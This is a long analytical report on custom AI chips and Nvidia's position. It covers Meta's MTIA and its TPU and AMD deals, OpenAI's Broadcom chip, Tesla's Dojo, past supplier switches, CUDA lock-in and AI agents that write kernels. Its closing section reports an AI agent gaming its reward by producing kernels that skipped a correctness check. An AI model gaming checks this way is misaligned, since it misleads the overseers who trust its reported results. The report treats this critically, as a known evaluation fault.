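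The second version, which Meta presented in April 2024, did much better. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (2025) reports that the chip cut the total cost of ownership, which is the lifetime cost of the hardware including power, by 44% compared with GPUs. Meta measured this itself, on its own models. The saving is still close to the halving of costs in the two-for-two rule, and Meta has enough of this work to recover a large design cost.

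#### Why ranking suits a custom chip

Every time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta chooses among thousands of posts and advertisements. A ranking model estimates how likely the person is to click on each one, watch it or buy what it advertises. The model holds enormous tables that give each user, page or product a short list of numbers. For each prediction, the chip looks up a few of these lists and runs them through a fairly small neural network.

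Such a model needs a lot of memory but reads only a tiny part of it at a time, so Meta could leave out high-bandwidth memory, one of the most expensive parts of an Nvidia GPU. The chip instead has 128 gigabytes of the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, plus 256 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor itself for data in constant use. It draws only about 90 watts.

The same choice makes the chip poorly suited to large language models. Its main memory supplies about 205 gigabytes per second, so reading all 128 gigabytes takes more than half a second. If a language model filled that memory and used all its parameters for every token, each user would get at most 1.6 tokens per second. By comparison, Maia 300 can read its entire 288 gigabytes of memory about 62 times per second.

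Like Google with its first TPU, Meta controls everything around its ranking models, and its apps supply a steady, predictable stream of requests. Developing a language model is less predictable because researchers keep changing its design. A training run can tie up thousands of linked chips for weeks, and a chip that arrives late or often breaks down can delay the model. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google will pay a lot to avoid such delays.

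The boundary can shift, though. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) refers to Meta scaling its recommendation systems tenfold. That would give MTIA more work, but larger ranking models may also need faster memory.

#### From ranking towards language models

In early 2025 Meta's executives hoped to be training models on in-house chips by 2026, and they partly succeeded. In March 2026 Meta said that its newer MTIA 300 chip was in production for training ranking models, and that the company had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference. It planned to use the next three versions mainly to run generative models, into 2027. But Epoch AI puts Meta's output far below Google's or Amazon's, and each MTIA chip is small.

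### Meta's deals for other companies' chips

Meta has turned to outside suppliers for chips to develop language models. *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (Arámburo) reports that Meta agreed in February 2026 to rent TPUs to train a new model, the same month it signed a deal for Nvidia's current and future chips. The Information reported at the time that Meta was also discussing buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027. Gülen (2026) put Meta's projected spending on AI infrastructure for 2026 at $135 billion.

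The list of agreements since August 2025 is long:

| Date | Seller | What Meta gets | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google Cloud | Cloud computing for six years | More than $10bn |
| September 2025 | CoreWeave | Computing that includes Nvidia GB300 systems | Up to $14.2bn |
| February 2026 | Nvidia | Current and future chips | Not known |
| February 2026 | AMD | Accelerators and computers over five years | 6 gigawatts |
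| March 2026 | Nebius | Computing over five years | Up to $27bn |
| February to April 2026 | Google Cloud | TPU rental over several years | Billions of dollars |
| December 2026, unsigned | Crux AI | TPU lease | About 375 megawatts, tens of billions of dollars |
| December 2026, unsigned | Google Cloud | TPU rental | Possibly tens of billions of dollars |

AMD gained more from this than Google did. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, valued the deal at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, or at least $60 billion in all. Deliveries were to begin in the second half of 2026. AMD's chips are GPUs, so this order would lower Nvidia's share even in the narrow GPU market, where it holds about 90%.

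Two of the deals go through neoclouds that depend on Nvidia. CoreWeave's chief executive said Meta would get Nvidia's latest systems, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nebius as a strategic partner of Nvidia. Nebius is to dedicate $12 billion of capacity to Meta from early 2027, and Meta has promised to buy up to $15 billion of the additional capacity that Nebius is building for other customers. Nvidia records any resulting sales under the neoclouds, not under Meta, so its accounts understate how much Meta relies on it.

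The entry for February to April may cover one agreement or two, since reports in February and April both describe a multi-year, multibillion-dollar rental of TPUs through Google Cloud.

#### The TPU leases of December 2026

The evidence for the two latest deals is a single Bloomberg report of 2 December 2026, which cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) and *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (财联社, 2026) both relay that report. The parties were still negotiating terms, and Meta, Google and the investment firm Blackstone declined to comment.

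Crux AI is a joint venture that Blackstone and Google unveiled in May 2026. Campbell reports in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* that Blackstone promised $5 billion to acquire 500 megawatts of TPUs, which the venture would use to sell computing. Meta's lease would take about three quarters of what Crux aims to rent out in 2027. The reported price is plausible, because Crux's $5 billion of equity and $22 billion loan come to about $54 million per megawatt, or $20 billion for Meta's part, before any profit. Crux has asked its banks to raise the loan to $29 billion to buy more TPUs.

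The 375 megawatts would make Meta one of Google's largest TPU customers, but it is modest for Meta, at about a sixteenth of its AMD order. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say Meta contracted for more than five gigawatts of outside capacity in the first half of 2026 alone.

Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October that the chips were serving AI in production. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) presents a joint project between Google and Meta to run models written in PyTorch, the widely used programming framework that Meta created, directly on TPUs. Three weeks later, *Optimizing Muse Spark Open on TPU v7 with SGLang-TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reported that engineers had tuned Meta's open model Muse Spark for the TPU v7. This much engineering work strongly suggests that Meta wants TPUs for more than negotiating a discount from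 Nvidia, though it may get one as well.

Some investors suspect that Meta is buying too much computing capacity. It has considered starting a cloud business to rent out spare computing, which led to talk of a glut earlier in 2026. 财联社 reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied having a surplus and said demand was so strong that renting out capacity was more profitable. If Meta becomes a cloud provider, it will have a new reason to own Nvidia GPUs, which are far easier to rent out than MTIA chips.

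### OpenAI's chip and its interest in TPUs

OpenAI started later than the others and hired Broadcom to help. In October 2025 the two companies said they had been working together for 18 months and planned to install 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, beginning in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. On 24 June 2026, a little over two years after the work began, OpenAI unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, which is mainly for inference. The main public evidence of its performance is still a claim by Tan, whose company, Broadcom, sells the chip, that it beats GPUs at half the cost.

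Ten gigawatts would be very large for a new programme. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a spring 2026 memo in which OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before, and planned to have 30 by 2030. If OpenAI meets both goals, its own chips will supply about five times its total 2025 capacity, and other companies' chips will still supply two thirds of its capacity in 2030.

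Nvidia could do well out of the remainder. In autumn 2025 OpenAI also announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 6 gigawatts of AMD's. Neither plan was a firm order, and Nvidia's began as a letter of intent. But on those figures Nvidia would supply a third of OpenAI's capacity in 2030, and that third would be more than five times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.

OpenAI's plans for TPUs are the least certain part. In mid-2025 it said that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. By November 2026, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) counted OpenAI among Google's TPU customers, along with Oracle, Anthropic and Meta. As evidence, it links to an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to work on TPU compilers, which translate a model into instructions for the chip. A company does not hire such people for a brief trial, but the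 advertisement does not show how many TPUs OpenAI will use or which chips they will replace.

### Which work moves first, and to whose chips

Companies tend to use their own chips first for inference in their own products. Google began with voice search and similar services, Meta with ranking, and Microsoft with Copilot. Each company knew how much work to expect and could move it back to ordinary hardware if the new chip performed poorly. Meta then moved on to training its ranking models, and later to running generative models. Training a leading language model is the last step. Google has done this on its TPUs, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI has done it on its own chips.

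A chip programme takes about four years to matter, even when it goes fairly well. Meta took that long to get from its 2020 design to a chip that did much of its ranking. If Microsoft keeps to its plan, it will need at least as long to get from announcing Maia 100 to making Maia its main system for inference. OpenAI got its first chip in two years with Broadcom's help, but Tan does not expect OpenAI to become Broadcom's second-largest accelerator customer until 2028. A large buyer that began designing a chip today would probably not take much business from Nvidia before 2030.

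Switching to another seller is much faster. Meta agreed to rent TPUs in February 2026 and was serving AI on them by October. Over the next few years, Nvidia may therefore face more competition from AMD and Google's TPUs than from newly designed in-house chips, at least among buyers with engineers good enough to use them. Meta's engineers expect to use several kinds of chip. Van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), one engineering leader from Meta and two from Google, told programmers in their talk *TorchTPU* that "mixed fleets are the new standard".

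So far these companies have added suppliers without dropping Nvidia, and none has announced a cut in its Nvidia orders. Meta turned to Nvidia when its first chip failed in 2022, but if a future MTIA chip fails, it can now send some of the replacement business to AMD or Google.

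## Tesla's Dojo and other attempts to replace a chip supplier

Tesla has tried twice to replace Nvidia with its own chips. It succeeded in 2019 with the computer that runs the driving software in its cars. Dojo, a supercomputer for training that software, failed, and Tesla shut it down in August 2025. Several of the same engineers worked on both projects, so they are easier to compare than most.

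### What Tesla wanted from Dojo

Tesla's cars record video as they drive, and Tesla trains its software on millions of clips. In 2021 it used several thousand Nvidia GPUs for this. Musk first mentioned a replacement, Dojo, in April 2019, and in August 2020 he said it was about a year away. Tesla presented the design in August 2021. Musk wanted the machine "to be really good at video training," as quoted in Cihak's *A look at Tesla's Dojo supercomputer shared at Hot Chips 34*.

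Most training accelerators keep a model's numbers in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, but Dojo's D1 chip had none. Tesla instead gave each of the chip's 354 small cores 1.25 megabytes of SRAM, which is much faster but takes up far more space per bit. Tesla joined 25 chips into a "training tile" that worked like one very large chip. Data could cross the tile very quickly, and Tesla could in principle keep adding tiles.

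A Dojo tile matched nine or ten of Nvidia's H100s in rated speed on 16-bit numbers, but it held only 11 gigabytes of SRAM, while that many H100s have more than 700 gigabytes of memory between them. Tesla put high-bandwidth memory on separate cards at the edge of the tiles, but that came to only about 108 gigabytes per tile, and data had to travel in from the edge. The design suited the fairly small vision models of 2021 better than the larger ones that followed.

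### Forecasts and deployment

In September 2022 Tesla was assembling one Dojo tile a day. Dojo began production work in the summer of 2023, about two years later than Musk had predicted. Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* described Tesla as "liberating itself from Nvidia" and reported its plan for 100 exaflops of computing by the end of 2024, which Byrne equated to more than 25,000 H100s. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Reaching 100 exaflops with D1s alone would have required about 266,000 chips, or 10,600 tiles, which Tesla would have needed 29 years to assemble at one tile a day.

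Morgan Stanley estimated in 2023 that Dojo could eventually add $500 billion to Tesla's market value. Musk was more cautious. In January 2024 he said that Tesla was pursuing both Nvidia's chips and Dojo, and called Dojo "a long shot worth taking because the payoff is potentially very high."

Tesla never stopped buying from Nvidia. In August 2023, within weeks of putting Dojo to work, it switched on a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s. By the end of 2024, it had about 50,000 H100s at its Texas factory. That summer, Musk had said Dojo would reach the equivalent of roughly 8,000 H100s by year's end. Even if it did, Dojo supplied no more than about a seventh of the two systems' combined computing power.

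### The shutdown

Musk still sounded confident in July 2025. Electrek (2025) quotes him as saying, "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great." On a call with investors that month, he said Dojo 2 would reach the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in 2026. He also suggested that Dojo 3 and AI6, a future chip for Tesla's cars and robots, might become "basically the same chip".

About two weeks later he closed the project. TTNews' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort*, a Bloomberg report, says that Tesla planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing and on Samsung for manufacturing. Peter Bannon, who led Dojo, was leaving, and about 20 team members had recently joined DensityAI, a start-up founded by Bannon's predecessor and two other former Tesla employees.

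Musk explained the decision by saying it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two very different chip designs, when its AI5 and AI6 chips would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". He also said that Dojo 2 had become "an evolutionary dead end" once "all paths converged to AI6". He said Dojo 3 would continue as a large number of AI6 chips on one board.

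### Dojo and Tesla's other chips in late 2026

That plan did not last. Tesla restarted work on Dojo 3 in January 2026, and in November it presented Dojo 3 as a separate training chip. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports that the new design no longer relies on SRAM and combines several smaller chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), Tesla gave no speed, memory size, manufacturing process or date for the chip, and appears to want at least some versions to work in space. Dojo 3 is therefore still a plan, and Tesla trains its software mainly on outside chips.

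The in-car programme is also running late. Musk first promised AI5 for the second half of 2025. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that Tesla had sent the finished design to Samsung, months after sending a version to TSMC. According to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Tesla said at its shareholder meeting on 3 December that volume production would come in the second quarter of 2027.

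A day before the meeting, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had scrapped AI4.5, the next chip planned for Tesla's cars. The developers had run into a limit on how fast the chip could read its memory, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which relayed the report. Higher memory prices had also doubled the cost of the current AI4 computer. Tesla will keep making AI4 until it finds an alternative, and is considering using AI5 and AI6 in cars, which it originally intended for robots and data centres.

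Musk has said that in cars and humanoid robots, AI5 could do two to three times as much work per watt as Nvidia's products, at about 10% of the cost (Lee, 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). Nobody outside Tesla can test that before the chip is in production. But the claim is about running Tesla's own models in its own machines, where the company has beaten Nvidia before.

### Why Dojo failed

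Tesla probably didn't need enough training chips to justify designing its own. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each, the 50,000 H100s in Texas cost about $1.25 billion. Byrne reported that Tesla expected to spend more than $1 billion on Dojo's hardware and development. If half of that went on development, Dojo had to save $10,000 on each of those 50,000 GPUs, or 40% of the price, for Tesla to break even. Musk's first reason for closing Dojo was also about scale, since a company with more work for its training chips could have afforded two designs.

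Nvidia's chips also improved faster than Tesla could build its own. The D1 was rated at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second when Tesla presented it in 2021, about 20% more than Nvidia's A100. By the time Dojo entered production in 2023, Tesla was installing Nvidia H100s, rated 2.6 times as fast as the D1. The Blackwell GPUs that followed were rated about six times as fast as the D1. Tesla needed a second-generation chip by 2024 to stay close, but it never put one into service.

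AI6 faces the same problem. Tom's Hardware expects it in 2029 or 2030 and estimates that it will be anywhere from about as fast as Nvidia's Rubin on 8-bit numbers to 2.6 times as fast. Nvidia is already shipping Rubin. A chip used only in cars and robots would not have to match a data-centre GPU, but AI6 is also meant to take over Tesla's training.

Tesla has replaced the D1's unusual memory with the kind that Nvidia and Google use, which is the best evidence against that choice. Dojo also had problems with power and cooling. Each tile drew 15 kilowatts, and a test in 2022 tripped an electrical substation in San Jose. These problems could have delayed Dojo even if the chip worked as planned.

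Software is a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it. Tesla left out features that ordinary processors use to track where data is, because those features become a burden in very large machines. Its compiler therefore had to plan data movement in advance. In 2022 Tesla said one tile could replace six GPU servers on some of its work and cost less than one server. If Dojo had done that across all of Tesla's training, the company would have had little reason to buy tens of thousands of H100s. Tesla hasn't said whether the software fell short on other models or the factory could not produce enough tiles.

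Staff departures are well documented, but they may have resulted partly from the project's troubles. *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value* (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023) reported that Ganesh Venkataramanan left in November 2023 after leading Dojo for five years. By then Tesla was buying H100s in bulk. The 20 employees who joined DensityAI, which Venkataramanan co-founded, left shortly before the shutdown. Losing them would have made Dojo 2 much harder to finish, but it does not explain why Dojo 1 stayed small.

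### Why the in-car computer succeeded

Tesla began designing its own in-car computer in 2016 and was installing it by the spring of 2019. At the launch, Tesla said the computer processed 21 times as many camera images per second as the Nvidia system it replaced and cost 20% less. Nvidia objected that Tesla had compared its new computer with the wrong product, and that Nvidia's best system for self-driving cars was faster than Tesla's. Nvidia was right, but Tesla only needed a computer that was fast enough for its own software and cheap enough to put in every car.

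Tesla needed so many car chips that the design cost per chip was small. Each car has two, and Tesla delivered about 1.8 million cars in 2023, so it needed about 3.6 million chips that year. A design that cost $200 million would have added about $55 to each chip. Tesla had to spread Dojo's costs over a few tens of thousands of chips at most.

Tesla's in-car chip also had an easier job than its Dojo training chip. It runs a trained model on images from a known set of cameras and doesn't have to coordinate with thousands of other chips. Tesla also has years to recover its cost. A car needs only enough speed for the software it runs, so Tesla can keep using its own chip even if Nvidia releases a better car computer. In training, a slower machine delays every new version of that software.

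Losing Tesla's in-car business hardly hurt Nvidia. Its automotive revenue fell from $700 million in the year to January 2020 to $536 million the following year, when the pandemic also closed car factories, but its total revenue rose by 53% that year. By the year to January 2025, automotive revenue had reached $1.7 billion without that business.

### Six other attempts

Large buyers have replaced suppliers of other hardware, and the effects on those suppliers have varied widely. The revenue figures below come from the suppliers' accounts, and the research firm IDC estimated Cisco's market share.

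| Buyer and supplier | Volume | Time to effect | The supplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple replaces Intel's processors in Macs | About 20 million computers a year | Under three years from the first model to the last | Revenue fell from $77.9bn in 2020 to $54.2bn in 2023 |
| Apple replaces Imagination's graphics designs in iPhones | More than 200 million phones a year | Five months from the announcement to the first phone | Faced losing about half its revenue; a private equity firm bought it that year for £550m |
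| Apple replaces Qualcomm's modems | One iPhone model at first | More than five years from buying Intel's modem business to the first phone | Revenue rose from $24.3bn in fiscal 2019 to $39.0bn in fiscal 2024 |
| Amazon replaces Intel and AMD processors with Graviton | More than 2 million chips by late 2023 | About five years from launch to half of new processors | Intel's data-centre revenue fell from $22.7bn in 2021 to $15.5bn in 2023 |
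| Google, Facebook and others stop relying on Cisco's switches | Google networks that could each link 100,000 servers | About ten years | Market share fell from about 60% to 44%, but sales rose |
| Cruise, a self-driving car company, tries to replace Nvidia | Fewer than 1,000 cars | Never | No visible effect |

Apple's switch to its own Mac processors looks fast because Apple had already done most of the work. It bought a team of chip designers in 2008 and had been putting its own processors in iPhones since 2010. It also controlled the Mac's operating system and supplied software that ran old programs on the new chips.

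Apple's departure explains at most a sixth of the later drop in Intel's revenue. Analysts generally put Apple at 5% of Intel's revenue or less, which would be at most about $3.9 billion in 2020, and Intel's annual revenue fell by nearly $24 billion over the next three years. A slump in PC sales after the pandemic did more damage. Intel had also fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing, which hurt it with every customer.

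The example of Amazon's Graviton processor has the same weakness. In December 2024 Amazon said that Graviton had supplied more than half of its new processor capacity for two years. But AMD's share of Intel-compatible server processors also rose, from about 3% in late 2018 to 23% five years later, and companies were diverting money from ordinary servers to Nvidia's GPUs. Intel's accounts don't show how much each of these contributed to its decline.

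Cisco is the closest example of a supplier whose share fell while its sales rose. Google started building its own data-centre switches in about 2005 because it could not buy large enough ones at an acceptable price, and Facebook and others followed. Between 2014 and 2023, the market for Ethernet switches grew from roughly $23 billion to $44 billion. Cisco's share fell from 60% to 44%, but its sales of these switches rose from about $14 billion to about $19 billion. The buyers usually bought the main chip in their switches from Broadcom rather than designing it themselves, and some bought finished switches from Cisco's rival Arista. Cisco responded in 2019 by offering its own switch chips separately, and later won back some orders from the largest data-centre companies.

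Imagination, a British designer of graphics circuits, had no such growth to protect it. When it disclosed in April 2017 that Apple planned to stop using its designs, its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Even this split was not complete, since Apple signed a new licence with Imagination in 2020.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, wanted its own chips because it was too small to get a good price from Nvidia. Its head of hardware told Reuters in 2022 that the company had been unable to negotiate at all. But its small size also left it with few chips over which to spread the design cost. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before the chips had reached a production vehicle. Three months later, General Motors announced that its future cars would use Nvidia's computers.

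### How well these cases predict what hyperscalers will do

Amazon's Graviton is the closest precedent, because Amazon is a hyperscaler that also rents out its suppliers' chips. It still buys Intel and AMD processors, mainly for customers whose software runs on them. If accelerators follow the same course, hyperscalers will eventually use their own chips for most new capacity but keep buying from Nvidia for years. Google has already done roughly that with its TPUs.

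Most accelerators will probably take longer than the five years Graviton took to go from launch to half of new capacity. Amazon built Graviton from processor cores licensed from Arm, whose designs nearly every phone uses, and customers could often move a program to it with little more than recompiling. Intel was also struggling when Graviton arrived, whereas Nvidia has so far kept to a yearly schedule of new products. On Graviton's timetable, Trainium, which Amazon launched in 2022, would make up half of Amazon's new accelerators in 2027, but it could well take longer.

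Nvidia has more to lose than Intel did when Apple left. Hyperscalers account for more than half of its data-centre revenue, and Microsoft alone accounted for about a fifth in 2025. That puts Nvidia somewhere between Intel, for which Apple was a minor customer, and Imagination, which got half its revenue from Apple. But the hyperscalers are separate companies whose own chips are at different stages, so they are unlikely to leave together unless a slump makes them all cut orders at once.

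Cisco's experience is encouraging for Nvidia only if the market keeps growing. Cisco lost about a quarter of its share over nine years, while the market almost doubled. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in one year. At that rate of growth, Nvidia could lose share much faster than Cisco did and still sell more.

In several of these cases, a rival supplier gained at least as much business as the buyer's in-house product did. AMD took business from Intel, and Broadcom and Arista took it from Cisco. AMD and Google now compete with Nvidia for Meta's orders in much the same way.

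### The failures nobody hears about

Of the eight projects described here, counting both of Tesla's, six replaced at least some of the supplier's products. That 75% is not a reliable estimate of an in-house chip's chance of success. Even if the eight were a random sample of all such projects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%.

These cases are also far from a random sample, because companies announce chips that work and have little reason to announce ones that don't. Dojo's closure became public through a leak, AI4.5 through two people who spoke to The Information, and Meta's abandoned inference chip through a news report. If a company drops a design before announcing it, the public may never find out.

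If failed chip projects become public less often than successful ones, the success rate can look much higher than it is. Suppose companies start 30 projects and 10 succeed. If every success becomes public but only a quarter of the failures do, outsiders see 10 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 67% instead of the true 33%. Huang's claim that most custom chips get cancelled may therefore be right, even though most of the well-known ones have survived. He has a commercial reason to make the claim, and nobody has published a full list of projects to check it against.

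## Whether software still ties buyers to Nvidia

Developers wrote most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so even a buyer with a good alternative to Nvidia's chips has to rewrite and retest some software to move its models. The largest buyers now spend little on this work compared with what they spend on chips, but for an ordinary cloud customer it can still cost more than the new chips save.

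### The layers of CUDA

CUDA is a software stack that Nvidia has built over two decades. Its lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out a single step, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel determines how to cut a large grid of numbers into tiles, where in memory to put each tile, and which circuits work on it. Chips differ in memory and circuits, so a kernel that is fast on one may be slow on another or not run at all.

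Few developers write kernels themselves. Nvidia supplies libraries of tuned ones, including cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and NCCL for passing data between GPUs. A framework, usually PyTorch, runs on top of these libraries and picks the kernel when a developer's code multiplies two matrices. Serving software such as vLLM or SGLang runs on top of the framework, grouping users' requests and dividing a large model among several chips.

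| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang |
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch through TorchTPU, JAX | PyTorch through TorchNeuron, JAX |
| Compiler and libraries | CUDA compiler, cuBLAS, NCCL | XLA | Neuron compiler, NKI Library |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | Pallas | NKI |

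The top two layers are now much the same on all three chips. The cost of switching comes mainly from the bottom two.

### Moving one model

Suppose a company has adapted an open language model in PyTorch, serves it with vLLM on Nvidia GPUs, and has written three CUDA kernels to speed it up. To move to TPUs, it first changes the device name in its code from "cuda" to "tpu". Many models need only that change to run on TorchTPU, the software that Google and Meta released in October 2026. Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and that the team ran the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. "Getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," Lee Howes, a Google engineering lead, said in The Stack. With Google's previous PyTorch software for TPUs, from 2020, developers had to mark which parts of a program to compile,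 and compiling was slow.

The three CUDA kernels will not run on a TPU, so the company has to rewrite them in Pallas or do without them. The model's dimensions may also be a poor fit for a TPU. In *TorchTPU: Running PyTorch Natively on TPUs at Google Scale*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) report that they often see models split their attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, into pieces 64 numbers wide. Current TPUs work best with widths of 128 or 256. A developer can choose a different width before training, but changing it in a finished model requires more training.

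Requests of varying length cause another problem. Google's compiler builds a program for a fixed input size, so a new size can force it to compile again. Rounding every request up to one of a few standard lengths limits recompiling but wastes some calculation.

Moving to Trainium involves similar work, including rewriting custom kernels in Amazon's NKI language. TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch run directly on Trainium, entered public beta on 19 October 2026, according to AWS (2026). Since August, Amazon has offered instructions that let a coding agent move a Hugging Face model to Trainium and check that it gives equivalent results.

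The company then has to test the model's answers as well as its speed, because a faulty port can produce fluent but wrong answers without any error message. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes such a fault on AMD's chips. With 64 requests running at once, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a mathematics test, compared with about 94% at all other loads. A company that tested at only one load could easily have missed the fault.

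Customers have to retest their models when Amazon updates its chip software. The October release changed the default number format in one matrix routine, which alters results without raising an error. Amazon is also ending support for an older inference library on its current chips, so customers who adapted their models to that library must move them again.

### Why the tie depends on the buyer

Porting software to a new chip is a one-off cost, like designing the chip, so it matters less to a buyer with more computing work to move. If moving and retesting a model costs $1 million and the new chips cut the cost of running it by 15%, the buyer breaks even once the model would have cost about $6.7 million to run on the old chips.

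| Buyer | Yearly spending on the work | Yearly saving | Time to recover $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | $5bn | $750m | Half a day |
| Hyperscaler with one internal workload | $200m | $30m | 12 days |
| Cloud customer | $2m | $300,000 | 3 years 4 months |

A laboratory has many models to move, so it would spend far more than $1 million, but even a $100 million software programme would pay for itself in seven weeks. Laboratories also employ people who can write kernels. Anthropic, for instance, already runs its models on three companies' chips. A laboratory's main worry is delay, since moving old models takes engineers away from improving new ones.

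A hyperscaler moving one internal workload has an easier technical job because it owns all the code, knows which operations the model uses, and can ignore the thousands of others that PyTorch offers.

A cloud customer may have nobody who can write a kernel, and its code may depend on libraries that nobody has tested on TPUs or Trainium. By the time it recovers the cost of switching, it will probably want a different model. Moving to Trainium also ties it to Amazon's cloud. According to 鲍, Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents called CUDA a main obstacle to adoption of the company's AI chips.

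Some of these customers avoid the problem by paying for access to a finished model instead of renting chips. The model's provider then chooses the hardware and usually has the engineers to switch away from Nvidia. If more companies buy AI this way, CUDA will protect less of Nvidia's business, even if switching away from it stays just as hard.

### Portable software

Triton, a language for writing kernels, hides some of the differences between chips. A developer describes the calculation on blocks of data, and the compiler generates the detailed instructions. Triton originally supported only GPUs. Meta's in-house MTIA chip works differently from a GPU, because its kernels send commands to fixed-purpose circuits. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) presents a compiler that turns Triton kernels written for GPUs into code for MTIA. Meta uses Triton kernels in production on the chip for 50% of model layers.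 Engineers wrote some of those kernels, and PyTorch's compiler generated others.

TorchTPU gives outside developers a similar shortcut. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains that vLLM and SGLang can use it to run their existing PyTorch code on Google's chips. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google has tested training with it on up to 8,000 TPUs and reached up to 52% of the chips' rated speed with an open model of 8 billion parameters. That is a good result, but it is Google's best figure, and a model this small is much easier to train efficiently than a leading one.

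Portable code can still be slow. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on Nvidia and AMD chips. These sessions are long, and the serving software has to keep track of which text each chip has already processed. On GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, Nvidia's chips produced tokens for as little as a fifth of what AMD's cost at 150 tokens per second per user. At that speed, AMD's tokens would have cost more even if its chips had been free, because the buyer would still have paid for power and buildings.

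That result used SGLang. With AMD's own serving software, ATOM, AMD's chips beat Nvidia's GB300 racks on performance per dollar over part of the range. The AMD chips were the same, so most of the earlier gap came from software. Most AI laboratories do not use ATOM in production because it lacks features they need. The test shows that poor software can cancel out a chip's entire price advantage, though it did not include TPUs or Trainium.

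Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's software lead has moved from individual kernels to serving one model across many machines. Operators can have some machines read prompts and others write answers. They can also spread a model's experts, the sections it switches on only when needed, over dozens of chips. Open software for Nvidia's GPUs has combined these methods since early 2024. AMD's first public instructions for combining them appeared in January 2026. The gap hurts buyers who rely on open software more than it hurts Google, which can build its own.

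### AI systems that write kernels

AI could make switching cheaper for everyone. If it cut the cost of the port in the example from $1 million to $100,000, the cloud customer would recover its money in four months.

The most striking result comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's AI got prompt processing for one model working on AMD's chips in about three days, a job that used to take up to 12 months, and wrote nearly all of the kernels. Prompt processing is only part of serving a model, and Anthropic sells the AI that did the work. But it has also announced that it will install two gigawatts of AMD's chips, so it has a lot to lose if the result is wrong.

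AI models write worse code for chips that appear rarely in their training data. They learned from large amounts of public CUDA code, and much less exists for Trainium or MTIA. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on kernel tasks for Trainium. With one attempt and no tools, it passed 6%. On a set of 150 tasks, an agent that could compile, test and correct its code passed 77.3%. The tests ran on first-generation Trainium, and pass rates do not measure how fast the kernels run.

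*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) tested AI agents on a still less familiar chip, from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The agents summarised the chip's sparse documentation, ran small programs to measure its behaviour, and wrote down which instructions the compiler rejected. After 12 days they had three kernels that ran on average 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each took at most 25% longer than the chip needs just to read the model's parameters from memory, so little room for improvement remained. A complete software platform would require much more than these three kernels.

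The owner of an in-house chip can make up for the lack of public code. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how Meta's agents search internal MTIA documentation. MTIA's software also gives detailed error messages, for instance when data does not start at a multiple of 32 bytes. According to *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), ordinary models can use these messages to correct GPU-style code for the chip.

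#### Faults in the scoring

An AI agent rewarded for writing fast kernels may produce kernels that only appear fast. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups from AI-written CUDA code, then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

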